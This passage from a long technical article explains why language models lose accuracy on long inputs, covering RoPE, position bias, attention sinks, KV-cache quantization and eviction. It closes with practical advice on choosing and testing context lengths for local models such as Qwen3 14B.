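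To find out which weakness matters in practice, the researchers built RoPE Profiler. It takes queries and keys that a model computed during a test and calculates how their scores would change at other distances. They applied it to Qwen3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources, with 2,211 examples per model. The inputs had nominal lengths of up to 16K tokens, well within the trained length of both models.

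Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to semantic reversal, and tasks that required finding the right item among several keys were more prone to positional insensitivity. The two models' task rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. They differed on the task of finding the item just before or after a given one in a list, which ranked among the three settings most prone to reversal for Qwen but between 34th and 38th for Llama.

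The researchers then changed the strength of the fast pairs in 5 or 10 percent of the heads, without any training. They weakened these pairs or stopped their rotation for tasks prone to reversal, and strengthened them for the other tasks. Accuracy improved by up to 20 percentage points in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen3 8B, and by up to 25 points in 32 settings for Llama.

These maximum gains probably overstate the benefit. The 20-point gain was on counting objects in 16K-token texts, where accuracy rose from 4 to 24 percent, or from one correct answer to six out of 25. The researchers also tried several strengths and reported the best for each setting, without checking it on new examples. Qwen's improvement from 58 to 66 percent in retrieving topics from a conversation is more convincing because it was measured on 150 questions.

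The tool's advice can also be wrong. For Qwen, it recommended weakening the fast pairs in the task about neighbouring list items. At the shortest length, every version of this change lowered accuracy, from 50 percent to between 25 and 42 percent. The test had only 12 examples, but the task depends on exact positions, so weakening the pairs that encode them may well do harm.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* links this trade-off to the training data by showing that the distances between related words in the training texts determine which rotation speeds a model learns to use. Slowing the rotations for a longer text therefore works if those distances grow in proportion to the text, but it can fail if they stay the same, as they do between neighbouring items in a list.

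### Why models favour the start and end

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage even in an untrained model. Suppose the input is "cats chase mice" and each layer replaces a token's vector with the average of that vector and the ones before it. After one layer, the vector for "mice" contains equal parts of all three tokens. The second layer averages three vectors that all contain some of "cats", but only one of them contains any of "mice", so the share of "cats" in the vector for "mice" rises to 61 percent.

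Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each token's incoming vector to the layer's result. If half of the vector comes from the token itself and half from the average, the last token gains an advantage too:

| Share in the vector for "mice" | cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers of averaging | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

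The token in the middle now has the smallest share. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for averaging without residual connections. After H layers, the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through a long text is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

relative to the average. With two layers, a token 1 percent of the way in has 4.6 times the average influence, and one in the middle has 0.7 times. With more layers, influence becomes even more concentrated at the start.

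Trained models don't average equally, so the formula describes only their starting point. Earlier theory predicted that in a deep model made only of attention layers, nearly all influence would come from the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that large modern models don't behave this way and tries to explain the difference by tracking the residual connections through the layers.

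Training can produce a position bias too. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes simplified models trained on sequences with the answer at the beginning, middle or end. Models using RoPE learned whichever preference the data contained. They did worse in the middle only when the training data favoured both the beginning and the end. Ordinary documents often have important information in their openings and conclusions, but the experiment doesn't show whether this causes the bias in large language models.

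Attention sinks add to the preference for the start of the context. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is clearly relevant, and many models learn to put the excess on the first few tokens. In a 4,096-token example from *FocuSFT* (2026), a model fine-tuned in the usual way gave 13.5 percent of its attention to the content of the context, and the sink took most of the rest. A different training method raised this share to 41.4 percent. A high weight on the first token doesn't necessarily mean the model uses the text there well.

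Some models have the most trouble using information at the beginning of the context. An and colleagues tested 13 open models with the question at the end and found that most failures involved information in the first third of the document. This fits the scarcity of long distances in training better than a general preference for the start. Chroma found no notable difference in accuracy across 11 needle positions, so the causal mask doesn't force every model to neglect the middle. But long-context training doesn't automatically remove position bias. Li and colleagues found that after conventional training at the full length, accuracy still depended strongly on where the evidence was.

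### Which explanation fits which failure?

Competition for attention is the most likely cause when a model finds the wrong one of several similar passages. This would explain why MRCR, with its nearly identical requests, is so much harder than finding a single needle. But the placement of the similar passages matters as well as their number. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on the word lists when the near-misses stood next to the answer than when they were scattered, although the simple softmax calculation would give the same result for both.

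If a model finds a fact near the question but misses the same fact far away, too little training at long distances is a more likely cause. The strongest evidence for this is that STRING improved results without changing the weights. But semantic reversal could produce the same symptom, and moving a fact changes its distance from the question, its RoPE angles and any position bias at once, so a user can't tell from the answers alone which cause is responsible. When a model finds the right part of a list but returns the neighbouring item, positional insensitivity is a plausible cause.

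State tracking needs another explanation, because the hosted models in Yen and colleagues' tests often failed at it despite nearly perfect recall. To follow thousands of swaps between cups, a model must both find the relevant swaps and apply them correctly. Better attention to distant tokens probably wouldn't be enough to fix these failures.

The best models' results show that none of the four problems sets a fixed limit on recall at the lengths tested so far. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores stay above 96 percent up to a million tokens. These scores don't contradict the theorems about RoPE, because a model can combine many heads, some better at content and others at position. But OpenAI's result doesn't show how the model avoids these problems, or whether it uses RoPE and full attention.

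Open models provide clearer evidence up to 128K tokens. The later version of Qwen3 30B-A3B uses RoPE and full attention in every layer and still scores 98.5 percent on recall at that length. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same kind of attention and position encoding but scores far lower, so the gap must come from differences in training, size or design details.

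## Does shrinking the KV cache make long-context answers worse?

On the 12 GB card from the earlier test, Qwen3 14B could hold 32,768 tokens only when the cache used 8 bits per number instead of 16. A program can also discard part of the cache, or the user can choose a model that needs a smaller one. Each method makes room for a longer text, but the answers may be worse than with a full cache.

### Fewer bits per number

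Cache quantization replaces each 16-bit number in the cache with a small whole number. llama.cpp divides keys and values into blocks of 32 numbers and stores one 16-bit scale with each block. To recover a number, the program multiplies the stored whole number by the scale. Because of the scales, the two common formats are slightly larger than their names suggest:

- q8_0 needs 32 × 8 + 16 = 272 bits per block, or 8.5 bits per number.
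- q4_0 needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits per block, or 4.5 bits per number.

The cache therefore shrinks to 53 or 28 percent of its 16-bit size. For Qwen3 14B with 32,768 tokens, that is 2.7 or 1.4 GiB instead of 5. Users set the format for keys with llama.cpp's `-ctk` option and for values with `-ctv`.

The largest number in a block determines the block's scale, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Suppose a format can store whole numbers from −7 to 7, and a block contains 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 and 7. The scale has to be 1 for the 7 to fit, so the other three numbers round to zero. If the last number were 0.7, the scale would be 0.1 and all four would be stored exactly.

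Keys do contain such outliers. *BitDecoding-FP4* (Du, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes large values that recur in the same few places in the key from token to token. Rounding errors in keys matter because the softmax amplifies them. An error that raises a key's score by 1 makes that key's weight 2.7 times as large relative to the other keys.

### Rotating the vectors before rounding

A program can spread an outlier over the whole block by rotating the vector before rounding it. The rotation is usually a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. For four numbers, this is ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The table shows the result of applying it to the block above.

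| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to round | 0.3, −0.4, 0.2, 7 | 3.55, −3.05, −3.65, 3.75 |
| Scale | 1 | 0.54 |
| Stored whole numbers | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 7, −6, −7, 7 |
| Recovered numbers | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0.27, −0.27, 0.27, 7.23 |

The outlier is now less exact, but the three small numbers keep their signs and roughly their sizes. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.29 to 0.08.

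This rotation has nothing to do with RoPE and is the same for every token. It doesn't change the attention calculation, because rotating a query and a key in the same way leaves their dot product the same. The result of attention is a weighted sum of rotated values, so the program only has to rotate it back.

llama.cpp has done this automatically for quantized caches since 1 April 2026, when the project adopted a change by its lead developer, ggerganov (2026), in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization*. To test it, ggerganov had gpt-oss-20b attempt the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025 eight times each, with low reasoning effort:

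| Cache | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.9% | – |
| q8_0 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| q5_0 | 25.4% | 32.5% |
| q4_0 | 2.0% or less | 21.7% |

At q8_0, the model got 13 more answers right out of 240 with rotation, and ggerganov wanted more data before relying on that gain. At q4_0 the gain from rotation is clear, but the model still solved over 40 percent fewer problems than with a 16-bit cache.

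Quantizing the cache can degrade very small models more than larger ones. Qwen3 0.6B had a perplexity of 13.7 with a 16-bit cache, 62.0 with q4_0 and still 46.3 with q4_0 and rotation. For Qwen3 8B, the same three figures were 7.3, 7.6 and 7.5. Rotation also slowed generation in a contributor's test of Qwen3 30B-A3B with a q4_0 cache, by 12 percent with an empty context and by 7 percent with 32,768 tokens.

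The first version didn't work with Gemma 4, whose sliding-window and full-attention layers have keys of different sizes. A few days later, *kv-cache : support attention rotation for heterogeneous iSWA* (ggerganov, 2026) added support for such models.

Some models hardly need rotation. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAW-INT4*, tested a simple 4-bit format with one scale for each key or value vector, so that an outlier affects all the numbers in the vector. These are the average scores on five reasoning and coding tests, in percent:

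| Model | 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 4-bit with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (thinking version) | 75.6 | 0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.8 | 0 | 70.0 |
| GLM-4.7 (358 billion parameters) | 77.9 | 77.2 | 78.0 |

Rotating only the keys worked about as well as rotating both keys and values. More complicated methods that adapt to each model's data added little once the vectors were rotated.

### How far do the predictions move?

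Perplexity is a poor measure of what quantization does to a model because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. A developer's note linked from ggerganov's change reports that three Gemma 4 chat models had 7 to 42 percent lower perplexity with a quantized cache than with a 16-bit one, even though their predictions had drifted from the original ones.

KL divergence measures that movement. Let P(x) be the probability of token x with the 16-bit cache, and Q(x) its probability with the quantized cache. Then

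KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If there are only two possible tokens and the 16-bit cache gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is:

- 0.04 if the quantized cache gives 80 and 20 percent
- 0.12 if it gives 70 and 30 percent
- 0.55 if it gives 40 and 60 percent, so that the other token becomes the more likely one

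localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* compares four models on about 250,000 tokens of text, with 16-bit weights and llama.cpp's rotation on. The average divergences were:

| Model | q8_0 | q4_0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.108 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.377 | 1.088 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.024 | 0.087 to 0.117 for the two Qwen models |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 0.039 | |

q8_0 has a reputation for being practically lossless. That seems fair for Qwen 3.6 on most texts but not for Gemma 4. With a q4_0 cache, the most likely next token of Gemma 4 26B-A4B was the same as with a 16-bit cache in only 68 percent of cases.

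The difference may come partly from the models' designs. Only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers have a growing KV cache, according to Marie (2026) in *Qwen3.6-27B KV Cache Quantization in vLLM*. The others are linear-attention layers, which cache quantization does not change. In Gemma 4 31B, all 60 layers store keys and values.

Qwen's average understates its divergence on long documents. At q4_0, the divergence was 0.581 on long documents, 0.086 on tool calling, and close to zero on coding, general chat, science and non-Latin scripts. Even at q8_0, it was 0.142 on long documents. A user who tries a q4_0 cache in a short chat may therefore notice no difference but still get worse answers about a long report.

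KL divergence doesn't measure how many answers become wrong. It rises when probability shifts between two synonyms, even if the answer means the same thing. A small average can also hide a few large changes at decisive points, such as the digits of a number. localbench measured predictions on existing text, so its results don't include errors that build up as a model continues from its own altered output.

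A small increase in average loss can hide a large drop in accuracy. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, rounded a different kind of memory from the KV cache, the fixed-size matrices of Qwen3.5 4B's linear-attention layers, to 8 bits. The average log-loss, whose exponential is the perplexity, rose by only 0.004, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.0 to 34.5 percent.

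### Tests on long inputs

Tests of the answers show the effect more clearly, though their results can depend on the software as much as on the number of bits. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested FP8, an 8-bit format that stores floating-point numbers instead of whole numbers. vLLM also does the attention calculation in 8 bits. On a needle test at 128K tokens, accuracy was 91 percent with a 16-bit cache and 13 percent with FP8.

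Most of the loss came from imprecise addition. To compute an attention result, the processor adds up one weighted value for every token in the context. In 8-bit mode, NVIDIA's Hopper data-centre chips keep too few digits of the running total. Similarly, if a calculator keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, so adding 0.4 a hundred times still gives 100 instead of 140. The error grows with the number of tokens, so a test with short prompts would probably have missed it.

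vLLM's developers fixed this by regularly moving the partial sums to a more precise register. Accuracy rose to 89 percent, so rounding the cache itself accounts for at most a small part of the original loss. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips don't need the fix.

With the fix in place, Kübler and colleagues ran MRCR, the recall test with several identical requests. They combined the scores at all lengths into one figure and calculated how much of it each model kept with an FP8 cache:

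| Model | Longest input | Share of the 16-bit score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128K | 97–98% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (later version) | 256K | 94–98% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1M | 100% |

The ranges come from testing each model with both 16-bit and 8-bit weights. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the gap was clearest at the longest inputs. On mathematics, science and coding problems with long written-out reasoning, two Qwen models lost at most 1 to 2 points.

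### TurboQuant and other caches below 8 bits

Google's *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) aims for 4 bits or fewer per number. It rotates each vector at random, which gives the vector's numbers nearly the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the original vector was. The best rounding levels for that distribution can be calculated in advance, so the method doesn't need a separate scale for every small block. One version uses an additional bit per number to store the sign of a random projection of the rounding error, which makes the estimated dot products correct on average.

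Zandieh and colleagues proved that, for a vector of length 1 stored at b bits per number, their method's expected squared error is at most 2.7/4ᵇ, and that no method can guarantee an error below 1/4ᵇ for every vector. Each additional bit divides both limits by four. These limits apply to the error in a vector, so they don't determine how many bits a model needs to answer correctly.

Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), in *TurboQuant*, a post on Google's research blog, concluded that the KV cache can be stored at 3 bits per value without any loss of accuracy. In their own tests, Llama 3.1 8B found a sentence hidden in texts of 4K to 104K tokens as reliably with a quarter of the cache memory as with all of it. On LongBench, which covers question answering, summarization and code, its average score was 50.06 with a 16-bit cache, 50.06 with 3.5 bits and 49.44 with 2.5 bits.

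Harder tests contradict that conclusion. Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, ran vLLM's version of the method on MRCR and on long reasoning tasks. The table shows the combined MRCR score of Qwen3 30B-A3B for inputs of up to 256K tokens:

| Cache | MRCR |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 45.8% |
| FP8 | 43.1% |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 43.0% |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | 42.3% |
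| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and 4-bit values | 33.5% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | 31.2% |

The differences among the first four rows are small enough to be partly due to chance. With 3-bit keys, the model lost more than a quarter of its score, mostly on inputs of 128K to 256K tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost less overall, but it lost up to 8 points at 64K tokens. On reasoning tasks, the thinking version of Qwen3 30B-A3B lost about 20 points with 3-bit keys.

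The two sets of results are compatible, because finding a single needle is too easy to reveal much damage. MRCR's passages are nearly identical, so a small error in a key's score can be enough to rank the wrong passage first.

With TurboQuant, vLLM processed only 66 to 80 percent as many tokens per second as with a 16-bit cache, because it has to convert the stored numbers back before using them. TurboQuant's advantage is that the 4-bit version holds up to 3.4 times as many tokens.

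Better rounding can make 4 bits work well even on MRCR. Du, Ng and colleagues compared several methods on thinking versions of Qwen3, using NVFP4, an NVIDIA format that takes up 4.5 bits per number including its scales. Their method, BitDecoding-FP4, rotates the keys and subtracts their average before rounding. It also represents each query as the sum of two 4-bit vectors, the second of which corrects the rounding error of the first. The scores are in percent:

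| Cache | Qwen3 4B: MRCR | Qwen3 4B: RULER needles | Qwen3 30B-A3B: MRCR | Qwen3 30B-A3B: RULER needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 38.8 | 96.3 | 43.4 | 98.4 |
| FP8 | 37.7 | 94.4 | 40.6 | 98.0 |
| NVFP4, ordinary rounding | 28.8 | 80.0 | 28.4 | 89.4 |
| NVFP4, BitDecoding-FP4 | 36.7 | 95.7 | 42.2 | 98.6 |

The last two rows use the same format, but ordinary rounding lowers the MRCR score by about a quarter to a third, while the better method lowers it by only 3 to 6 percent. BitDecoding-FP4 also does the attention calculation in 4 bits, which requires rounding the attention weights too. In long reasoning texts, ordinary rounding would turn nearly 90 percent of the blocks of these weights into zeros. The method prevents most of this by scaling the weights up first.

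Other studies also show that the number of bits alone doesn't determine the loss. In *UltraQuant* (2026), a 4-bit cache left Qwen3.5 35B's score on four RULER tasks unchanged at 99.4 percent, while MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 74.0 to 67.1 percent. *D-Quant* (2026) reports that most methods that use very few bits do reasonably well on short texts but lose accuracy quickly as the text grows. Its method, which uses 2.26 bits per number, stayed within a point of the 16-bit cache's average score on RULER for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

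### Discarding tokens

Eviction saves memory by removing the keys and values of some tokens. The simplest rule is to keep only the most recent tokens. If the model was trained to attend to the whole text, this rule fails as soon as it removes the first few tokens, even if they contain nothing of interest.

The cause is the attention sink, the large weight that many heads put on the first tokens when nothing else is clearly relevant. Suppose a sink receives 80 percent of a head's attention and all the other tokens share 20 percent. Without the sink, the softmax distributes the full 100 percent among the other tokens, making each of their weights five times as large. A head that would have contributed almost nothing now adds a strong, meaningless signal.

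*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. It numbers positions within the cache instead of within the whole text, so the RoPE angles stay in the range used in training. Models using it produced fluent text over sequences of up to four million tokens without the cache growing. The sink also deserves care in quantization. BitDecoding-FP4, for example, keeps the first 16 tokens at 16 bits.

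A model that can run indefinitely in this way doesn't retain all of its earlier input. With four sink tokens and a window of 1,020, the cache holds 1,024 tokens. If a user gives their name at token 2,000 and asks for it at token 100,000, the cache no longer holds the name's keys and values. Perplexity still stays low because the next word usually depends on the last few sentences.

Some information can remain after its tokens leave the window, because the vectors of later tokens may have already absorbed part of it. In a model with 32 layers, a fact could in principle pass from window to window over about 32,000 tokens. But each transfer has to happen before the model processes the question, so the fact isn't guaranteed to survive. llama.cpp's context shift has the same limitation.

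More selective methods, such as SnapKV and PyramidKV, are designed to keep the tokens that received the most attention. In Zandieh and colleagues' needle test, both did worse than TurboQuant when each method had a quarter of the full cache memory. Unlike a badly rounded key, a discarded key can no longer be found. Selection is riskiest in a long chat, because a passage that was irrelevant to the first question may contain the answer to the fifth.

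Eviction may also save less memory than expected. Jia and colleagues point out that software with paged allocation can reuse a block only when all of its tokens have been evicted. If a method discards 15 of the 16 tokens in a block, it frees no memory from that block.

### Models trained with a smaller cache

Gemma 4 31B also discards most of its old keys and values, yet it had nearly perfect recall at 128K tokens in Yen and colleagues' tests. Unlike a model running StreamingLLM, it keeps the keys and values for every token in ten of its 60 layers, and it had to rely on those layers for distant text throughout its training. Kimi Linear, which uses a fixed-size memory in most of its layers, did about as well.

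These models differ from full-attention models in many other ways, so their scores don't show which layers are responsible for recall. Shin's experiment with Qwen3.5 4B does, because it damages one kind of memory at a time. The model has 8 full-attention layers with a KV cache and 24 linear-attention layers, each of which summarizes the text so far in a state of fixed size. The needle tests had 50 examples at each length, and the mathematics test had 200 problems. The scores are in percent:

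| What was rounded | Needle, 4K tokens | Needle, 16K tokens | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (16-bit) | 100 | 100 | 60.0 |
| KV cache to 4 bits | 100 | 100 | 59.5 |
| KV cache to 2 bits | 94 | 92 | – |
| State to 8 bits | 100 | 100 | 34.5 |
| State to 4 bits | 96 | 100 | 4.5 |

With a 4-bit state, the model solved hardly any problems but still found almost every needle. The exact wording of a distant passage therefore seems to come from the few full-attention layers. Results from the smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B support this more strongly, because rounding its KV cache to 2 bits cut its needle scores from 100 percent to 32 percent at 4K and to 54 percent at 16K. Neither test is hard or very long, so the result may not hold for recall among many similar passages.

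The state is sensitive to rounding because the model rewrites it at every token. A key is rounded only once, but the state is rounded again after each change, so small changes can disappear. If the stored values are whole numbers and each token should add 0.3, the value stays at 0. Shin fixes this by saving the rounding error and adding it to the next change. The value then rises to 1 after two tokens, and the model's GSM8K score with an 8-bit state returns to 60.0 percent.

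Users don't normally encounter this problem, because the common runtimes keep the state at 16 bits even when they quantize the KV cache. There is little reason to quantize the state as well for long contexts. At 32,000 tokens, reducing Qwen3.5 4B's state from 16 to 6 bits would save only 1.4 percent of the memory the cache and state use together, while a 4-bit KV cache would save most of that memory.

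## How can a user choose and test a context length?

The context length has to cover the longest prompt a user expects, plus the answer. A longer setting may fit in memory only with changes that can make the answers worse.

### Qwen3 14B on a 24 GB card

Suppose a user wants to run Qwen3 14B at its declared limit of 131,072 tokens on a 24 GB graphics card. If the system keeps 0.75 GiB for itself, as it did on the 12 GB card, about 23.2 GiB remain. The weights and working memory take up about 8.4 GiB. At 160 KiB of cache per token, these are the main options:

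| Context length | Cache format | Cache | Total | YaRN factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 16-bit | 5.0 GiB | 13.4 GiB | None |
| 65,536 | 16-bit | 10.0 GiB | 18.4 GiB | 2 |
| 131,072 | q4_0 | 5.6 GiB | 14.0 GiB | 4 |
| 131,072 | q8_0 | 10.6 GiB | 19.0 GiB | 4 |
| 131,072 | 16-bit | 20.0 GiB | 28.4 GiB (doesn't fit) | 4 |

The q8_0 version fits with about 4 GiB to spare. But it runs the model at four times its native context length, with both YaRN and a quantized cache, either of which can lower accuracy.

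Qwen3 14B's RULER scores with YaRN give some idea of how much accuracy falls as the context grows. With thinking mode off, its error rate rises from about 4 percent at 32K tokens to 15 percent at 128K. In thinking mode, it rises from about 8 to 21 percent, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The Qwen team suspects that written-out reasoning adds little to retrieval tasks and may interfere with them. These scores don't measure the additional effect of a quantized cache.

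A full window is also slow. Reading 131,072 tokens takes almost eight times as much computation as reading 32,768. On a card that reads 1,000 GB per second, the model would write at most about 49 tokens per second with 131,072 tokens in a q8_0 cache, compared with 70 with 32,768 tokens in a 16-bit cache.

A 32,768-token context with a 16-bit cache is the better choice for documents that fit in it. For a document of 50,000 tokens, the user can set the context to 65,536 and keep the 16-bit cache. Qwen's model card, which FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights* reproduces, recommends a YaRN factor of 2 for that setting. The 131,072-token setting makes sense only for texts that don't fit in 65,536 tokens.

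Thinking mode needs extra context for the reasoning. According to Qwen3's model card, the 40,960 tokens in the model's configuration consist of 32,768 for the output and 8,192 for a typical prompt. A 25,000-token document in a 32,768-token window leaves fewer than 8,000 tokens for both the reasoning and the answer. The user can switch thinking off or choose the 65,536-token setting.

### Ollama's two recommendations

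Ollama advises users to use a model's maximum context length "for best performance" and to avoid moving the model to the CPU. For agents, coding tools and web search, it recommends at least 64,000 tokens.

A user can't follow both recommendations with Qwen3 14B, because Ollama's model library lists a 40K window for it, which is below the recommended minimum for agents. With Qwen3 30B-A3B, a user with a 24 GB card can't follow the first recommendation in full. The library lists a 256K window and a 19 GB file, and at 96 KiB per token the full cache would need another 24 GiB, so part of the model would have to move to system memory.

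Setting the context length to the model's maximum is reasonable if everything fits on the card at 16 bits without additional RoPE scaling. Unused cache space hardly affects speed, and a large allocation prevents truncation. The maximum is easiest to fit with models whose caches grow slowly, such as Gemma 4 12B. Some newer models also rely on long reasoning. The model card for Qwen3.5 9B, as copied on AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B* page, advises keeping at least 128K tokens "to preserve thinking capabilities". But the maximum doesn't improve answers if a shorter context already had enough room, and filling it with text can make them worse.

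The 64,000-token recommendation makes sense for agents that reason at length. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B a window of about 49,000 tokens and had it fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified test. When the history was not shortened, 102 of 200 sessions ended because the reasoning in a single turn used up the remaining window. Only two ended because the conversation no longer fit. The prompt typically had fewer than 18,000 tokens at the last successful turn, so conversation length alone would have led a user to underestimate the context the agent needed.

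A longer context doesn't help every agent. In a related test, Qwen3 8B usually submitted its solution after about ten turns, with prompts that peaked at 5,000 to 8,000 tokens. It solved its task in at most 2 of 50 sessions in any configuration. Most of a 64,000-token window would have gone unused, and the user would have needed a better model instead.

### A test with real questions

Published scores can't show how a particular model, with particular settings, handles a user's own documents. A small test can:

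1. Write about 50 questions on real documents, with answers you have checked. Mark the passages that each answer needs.
2. Ask each question with only those passages. This is the short control.
3. Add other real text until the inputs reach, for example, 8,000, 16,000 and 30,000 tokens. Use the same questions at every length, and leave room for the answer.
4. Place the needed passages near the beginning for a third of the questions, in the middle for another third, and near the end for the rest. Keep each question's position the same at every length.
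5. Include similar but wrong passages, such as last year's version of the same report. Word the question so that only one passage is correct.
6. Keep the model, sampling settings and output limit the same, and write down how many prompt tokens the program processed.

The similar passages matter because a model can find an isolated fact and still confuse similar entries. In *Double-P* (2026), Qwen3 8B scored 100 percent on RULER's three single-needle tasks at 64K tokens. On the hardest task with many similar keys, its score fell from 96.5 percent at 32K to 31.0 percent at 64K, a drop that a single-needle test would have missed.

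The short control shows whether the model can do the task at all. If it fails there, a different context length won't help. Some tasks, such as finding the most frequent category in a log, have no short control because all of the text matters. Arjmandi handled such tasks by shortening the text and recalculating the correct answer for the part that remained.

Fifty questions give only a rough score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95 percent margin is about

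1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 40 of 50 correct, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 69 to 91 percent. Four times as many questions would halve the margin. For the 17 or so questions at each position, the margin is about 19 points, so only large differences between positions are likely to reflect more than chance.

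Comparing each question's results at two context lengths gives more information than comparing the total scores. Suppose the model gets 40 answers right in the short control and 34 at 30,000 tokens. If length made no difference, each answer that changed would be as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

| Right only in the short control | Right only in the long input | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
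|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |

Both rows have the same totals, but the first is better evidence of a real loss. VG and PS used the same kind of comparison.

Running a question several times helps if the answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing more questions. Qwen's model card warns against always picking the most likely token in thinking mode, because this can cause endless repetition. Some variation is therefore unavoidable. Users should judge whether an answer is correct instead of comparing its wording. *KV Cache on 16 GB GPUs*, a practitioner's guide, describes a test in which a q8_0 cache changed the text of the answers to the large majority of prompts, although average scores can stay almost the same.

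The guide recommends starting with a 16-bit cache and changing one setting at a time. On the 24 GB card, the user could run the 30,000-token inputs with the ordinary settings, repeat them with a YaRN factor of 4, and then switch the cache to q8_0. It would make sense to test inputs of 60,000 and 120,000 tokens only after that. If the answers get worse in either of the first two comparisons, the settings are the cause, because the input hasn't changed.

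To save time, the user can ask several questions about the same long text, placing each one after the text. The software can then reuse the cached text and process only the new question.

### Telling the failures apart

If the model does well in the short control but badly on long inputs, there are several possible causes:

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The model seems unaware of part of the input, or the answer breaks off | Compare the number of prompt tokens processed with the length of the input |
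| Spill into system memory | The answers are fine but very slow | Halve the context length and repeat a short prompt; a large gain in speed points to a spill |
| Missing or wrong RoPE scaling | Answers are good up to the native length, then fail | Look up the scale in the startup log; llama.cpp shows a `freq_scale` of 0.25 for a factor of 4 |
| Cache quantization | Long inputs do worse than with a 16-bit cache | Repeat the same prompts with a 16-bit cache |
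| Length itself | Errors remain after the other checks | Repeat the question with only the relevant passages |

It's best to check for truncation first, because the other comparisons mean little if the model never received the whole text.

If a model runs far beyond its native context length without RoPE scaling, the text itself deteriorates, so a user would probably notice. Leaving scaling on when the model doesn't need it is harder to spot. Tang and colleagues found that YaRN, a RoPE scaling method, raised the perplexity of the base version of Qwen3 8B from 9.3 to 11.5 at 32K tokens, but text of that quality still reads well.

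To check whether quantizing the cache does damage, the user needs a context length at which the 16-bit cache also fits. The 24 GB card can hold Qwen3 14B with a 16-bit cache of about 97,000 tokens. The user can compare the 16-bit and q8_0 caches at 90,000 tokens, with the same YaRN factor, to get a good idea of how q8_0 performs at 120,000.

If answers get worse because of the length of the text itself, no setting fixes this. The user has to give the model less text at a time, by selecting passages, splitting the text or summarising it.

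### Retrieving passages

Retrieval software cuts a document into passages, looks for those that best match the question, and gives only these to the model. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, compared this with supplying the full text, using 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens. Simple retrieval gave the model the three best-matching passages of 512 tokens each. In the other version, the model could search up to eight times, changing its search terms as it learned more. These are some of the scores, in percent:

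| Model | Window | Three passages | Repeated searches | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1M | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1M | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B, thinking off | 32K | 44.8 | 50.4 | 0 (too long) |

For books that fit in the window, giving the model the full text scored 10.9 points higher on average than simple retrieval and 4.4 points higher than repeated searches. The advantage depends on the model, and GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from having the whole book.

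The models all scored between 43.5 and 52.3 percent with three passages. The search evidently limited the results more than the models did, since even a strong model can't use a passage it never receives. With repeated searches, at least one model solved 72.6 percent of the problems that none had solved with three passages.

This was a severe test for retrieval because three passages come to only about 1,500 tokens. A 32,768-token window can hold more than 50 such passages. Including more of them makes it more likely that the right one is there, but also adds distractors. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a method that limits distractors by having the model read the retrieved pages in small groups, best matches first, and stop once it can answer. The method matched or beat reading all the pages at once and used less than half the tokens on average.

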